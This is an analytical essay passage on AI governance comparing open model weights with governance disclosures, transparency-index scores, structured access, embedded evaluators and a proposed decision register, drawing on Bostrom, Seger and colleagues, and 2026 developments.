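| OpenAI's August restrictions on Astra, 2026 | Work paused | Yes | Probably | High | The July attack |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | Training stopped for 11 days | Uncertain | Uncertain | High | The September incident |
| Anthropic's summer pause, 2026 | Some training and tests stopped | Pledge already withdrawn | Not applicable | Uncertain | Its own incidents |
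| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Release held back | No clear rule | Uncertain | Probably high | Incidents, regulators, customers |
| Amodei's promise on pace, 2026 | Not yet tested | Yes | No definite trigger | Potentially very high | Not applicable |

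## Can openness about governance replace releasing model weights?

Outsiders often can't see whether an AI company has kept a promise, and they can rarely force it to keep one. Some people would therefore rather have a model's weights, so that they can run and study the model without trusting the company. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models private, but they publish charters, safety policies and details of their share structures. Whether these disclosures are an adequate substitute depends on why people want the weights.

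### Bostrom's kinds of openness

The question goes back to *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He distinguished openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and pointed out that a developer can be open about some of these and closed about others. He asked how each kind of openness would affect two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and ensuring that whoever controls it uses it for the common good.

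Openness about code and science worried him because it helps rivals catch up. Suppose a leading developer needs six months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its model is ready. With a year's lead, it can take the six months and still be first, but if everyone has the same algorithms, a less careful developer may overtake it during the pause. A developer faces the same problem if the safe version of its model is much slower than the unsafe one.

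Releasing weights gives rivals more than releasing code does. Bostrom assumed that rivals with the same code would still differ in computing power and data. A developer that releases weights also gives away the result of an expensive training run, so its rivals can start from the finished model.

Bostrom called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much about other things. He also generally welcomed openness about goals and governance. It should help projects whose goals many people share, and a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it. He was less sure about openness about capabilities because it helps society prepare but may also intensify the race.

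The argument about goals works only if rivals believe what a company publishes. A company gives up almost nothing by stating a goal, and companies have since changed theirs several times. Bostrom partly allowed for this by also suggesting that developers own stock in each other and run joint research ventures, which would give them a financial interest in one another's success.

A year later, in the last paragraph of its Charter, OpenAI similarly predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing "while increasing the importance of sharing safety, policy, and standards research". The paragraph does not commit OpenAI to sharing more of this research.

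### What people want from open weights

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes a case for open weights. It was written for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. It lists benefits for outside scrutiny, research, innovation and the spread of power. Another aim of openness is to hold companies responsible for what they do. Governance disclosure does badly on most of these aims.

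Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what happens inside it and attack it with the same tools that criminals would use. A company might say in its governance disclosures that an outside firm tested the model, but readers could not repeat the test.

Governance disclosures, such as the names of board members, can't replace model weights for some independent research. Studying how a model reaches its answers sometimes requires direct access to the weights. Researchers who have a copy can also repeat an experiment on the same model years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model that it runs itself.

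Releasing model weights widens access and competition in ways that publishing a certificate of incorporation does not. A start-up can build on a released model without paying to train its own, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it to their needs.

Released weights can protect people from one company's control by giving them an alternative to that company, while disclosure only describes the control. Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares could read in the prospectus that the founders would outvote them, but this gave them no more votes. However, released weights spread power less evenly than they might seem to, because running and adapting the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. They make this point about criminals, but it applies equally to schools and small businesses.

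A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own servers can keep using it even if the developer raises prices, changes its terms or goes bankrupt. Governance disclosures can at most show the hospital who has the power to change the terms.

**Accountability for decisions.** Here, governance disclosures are more useful than weights. Suppose a company releases a model despite a warning from its own staff, and the model then helps somebody make a dangerous toxin. Researchers with the weights could reproduce the failure, but they would need records of the decision to find out who gave the warning, who overruled it and whether the board knew.

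Governance disclosure can therefore replace open weights for only one of the six aims, and only if it covers decisions as well as structures. Much of what companies publish now describes structures. OpenAI, for example, says its safety committee can halt a release but does not say whether it ever has.

### Are companies that release weights more open about themselves?

A company can release model weights, disclose a lot about itself, or do both. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices.

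The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method researchers adapted to score the White House commitments, covers companies that release weights and companies that don't. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and oversight. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time, and each company could then challenge its scores.

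The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. The drop in the average probably exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators, made others stricter and assessed a different group of companies.

The five companies whose main model had open weights scored 50 on average, against 35 for the other eight, based mostly on the individual scores in AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*. IBM accounts for most of this gap. Without it, the open group's average falls to 39. The open group's median, with IBM included, is lower than the other group's, at 32 against 37.

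Wan and colleagues conclude that releasing weights correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, averaged 81 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second with 72 without releasing the weights of its main model. The correlation is also fragile because it rests on so few companies. The type of customer may explain the scores better. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which want to know where a model's training data came from before they rely on it.

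The two kinds of openness differ most clearly in the scores for particular subjects. The table shows the share of indicators that each of four companies met.

| Subject | OpenAI (closed) | Anthropic (closed) | Meta (open) | DeepSeek (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Computing power used to build it | 0% | 0% | 22% | 44% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
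| Safeguards built into the model | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 29% | 0% |

OpenAI's scores fit the forecast in its Charter, since it disclosed almost nothing about how it built its model and much more about safety. But the secrecy may have reasons other than safety. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers disclose little about training data because of copyright lawsuits, and little about computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage.

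Only a few of the index's 100 indicators are about who makes decisions. One is whether a company has published an organisation chart of the teams that develop and deploy its main model. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had done so, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had not. Others cover whistleblower protection and whether any body reviews a model before release. A company could therefore score well while revealing little about its governance.

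### When a company changes its mind

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes the risks of releasing weights, which a developer can't recall. If somebody finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason to keep the old one. Skilled users can also remove a model's safeguards or train it further to give it harmful abilities.

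By contrast, a company can stop disclosing information whenever it likes, unless a law or contract prevents it. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not, even though it was among the most transparent companies. According to Stanford University (2025), Google was so late with its documents on Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned it about its public commitments to release them.

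Governance disclosures usually stay available once a company has published them, but they go out of date quickly. A list of trustees from 2024 is a poor guide to who would oversee a decision in 2026. A model downloaded in 2024 still works as it did then, although newer models may outperform it.

Meta's record shows both sides of this difference. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta to open-source AI in an open letter. He argued that Meta could afford this because, unlike its rivals, it didn't make money selling access to models. A year later he wrote in his essay on superintelligence that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". By then Meta had released the weights of its Llama 4 models, but without the technical report that developers usually publish. Its score on the transparency index fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025.

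In April 2026 Meta launched a model, Muse Spark, and kept its weights private. But in August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, according to Hindustan Times.

Releasing a model's weights commits the company only for that model. Businesses that had downloaded Llama could go on using it, but any that expected Meta's best models to stay open had relied on a promise that Zuckerberg could change as easily as OpenAI can rewrite its Charter. Bostrom had warned that a policy of openness can't be a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI if the developer can reverse it.

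Governance disclosure would have helped these businesses more than the weights did. Meta's yearly proxy statement shows how much of the shareholder vote Zuckerberg controls. A careful reader could have concluded that the policy would last only as long as he thought it suited Meta.

### Options between open and closed

Seger and colleagues argue that some future models will be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first, and propose other ways for developers to provide many of the benefits of open release. One is staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access and watches for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, releasing four increasingly large versions over nine months. But if the last stage is releasing the full model's weights, the developer can't take them back.

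Another option is structured access, in which the developer runs the model itself and lets people use it through an interface, where it can filter requests and block users. It can give approved researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers. This can work well for inspecting a model, but ordinary access often isn't enough. Five of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed that they gave outside researchers free credits to use their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they offered more specialised access and how many people had it.

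The main weakness of structured access is that the developer decides who gets it. Researchers may hesitate to publish embarrassing results if the developer can cut them off. Structured access also does not help a customer that wants to keep using a model after the developer has withdrawn it.

Seger and colleagues also recommend democratic oversight of how companies develop and govern AI. This comes closer to limiting one company's control, because people outside the company would have a say in its decisions. The public can't oversee decisions it doesn't know about, so governance disclosure would be a necessary first step, but disclosure alone wouldn't give anyone a say.

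Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to allow, could see things that weights don't show, such as staff objections or tests the company decided not to run. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares these evaluators with bank supervisors and finds the plan too weak. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. Banks also know in advance how a supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend.

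In their view, an evaluator who works in the company's offices and has a right to publish has none of these advantages. They want a shared fund to pay evaluators, deadlines for answering evaluators' concerns, and a power to halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. They may undervalue the right to publish, since a company could lose customers and investors over a critical report. But that right would help little if the company could end the arrangement before the report appeared.

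### A governance map and a decision register

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed that AI companies publish a governance map, which shows who can halt a training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body must be told about an override. This is the most relevant part of their proposal, and a company could do it immediately and alone.

The company would also keep a register of important decisions. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. A public summary would name the person responsible and show whether anyone objected. The objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak up safely.

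A register like this would have recorded facts that outsiders couldn't find out in 2026, such as whether Google evaluated its updated Deep Think mode before releasing it, or who decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither entry would have had to include anything that helped a competitor build a better model.

The proposal also has weaknesses, and three of its authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. Until there is an outside supervisor, the company would write its own register. It could count only the final release as a "decision", even though earlier choices about training and testing may have made that release almost inevitable. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves expect many companies to publish answers that are "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". They would accept an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a power to stop that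 somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders can use a governance map to see where to apply pressure. If a company named the one official who could withdraw a model from military use, the government would know whom to pressure. A company could also stop publishing the map or the register as easily as any other disclosure, so they want contracts and then laws to follow.

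The table compares these options with released weights.

| Aim | Released weights | Structured access | Evaluators inside the company | Governance map and decision register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the model | Yes, for anyone | Yes, for approved users | Yes, for the evaluators | No |
| Independent research | Yes | Partly, on the developer's terms | Hardly | No |
| Wide access and competition | Yes | Access, but little independence | No | No |
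| Protection against one company's control | Partly, since large models are expensive to run | No | Only if they can stop a decision | No, but it shows who has control |
| Continuity | Yes | No | No | A warning at most |
| Accountability for decisions | No | No | Yes, if they can publish | Yes, if the entries are complete |

### The strongest reply from advocates of open weights

Advocates of open weights can point out that every alternative leaves the company in charge. The company chooses the researchers, admits the evaluators and writes the register, and it can usually end any of these arrangements. Google withdrew its pledge on weapons, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Releasing weights is the one commitment a company can't withdraw. Seger and colleagues consider this irreversibility a danger, but it also makes the commitment credible, as Bostrom's reasoning about reversible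 openness implies.

Supporters of releasing weights can also argue that accountability is a poor substitute for independence. Customers who can run a model themselves can carry on without the company, so they have less need to know how it makes its decisions. If they depend on the company, they may still have to accept a harmful decision even when they know exactly who made it.

Keeping weights private is not always safer. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can run open models on their own systems to look for vulnerabilities, without depending on a few suppliers. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk.

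This reply is convincing for models whose worst misuse society could tolerate. In 2023 Seger and colleagues thought that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. By 2026 that was harder to say of the most capable models, since OpenAI itself had judged that Astra might have reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. If a model proves far more dangerous than its tests suggested, a company can withdraw it if only the company runs it, but people can go on using it if the weights have been released.

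Even a company that fully accepts the argument for open weights still needs to explain its decisions, because nobody can correct a mistaken release afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to place a supervisor. Any effective check must therefore come before release, when a record of who objected could still change the outcome. Tse and colleagues, writing partly for a developer of open models, also want stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because the developer loses most of its control after an open release.
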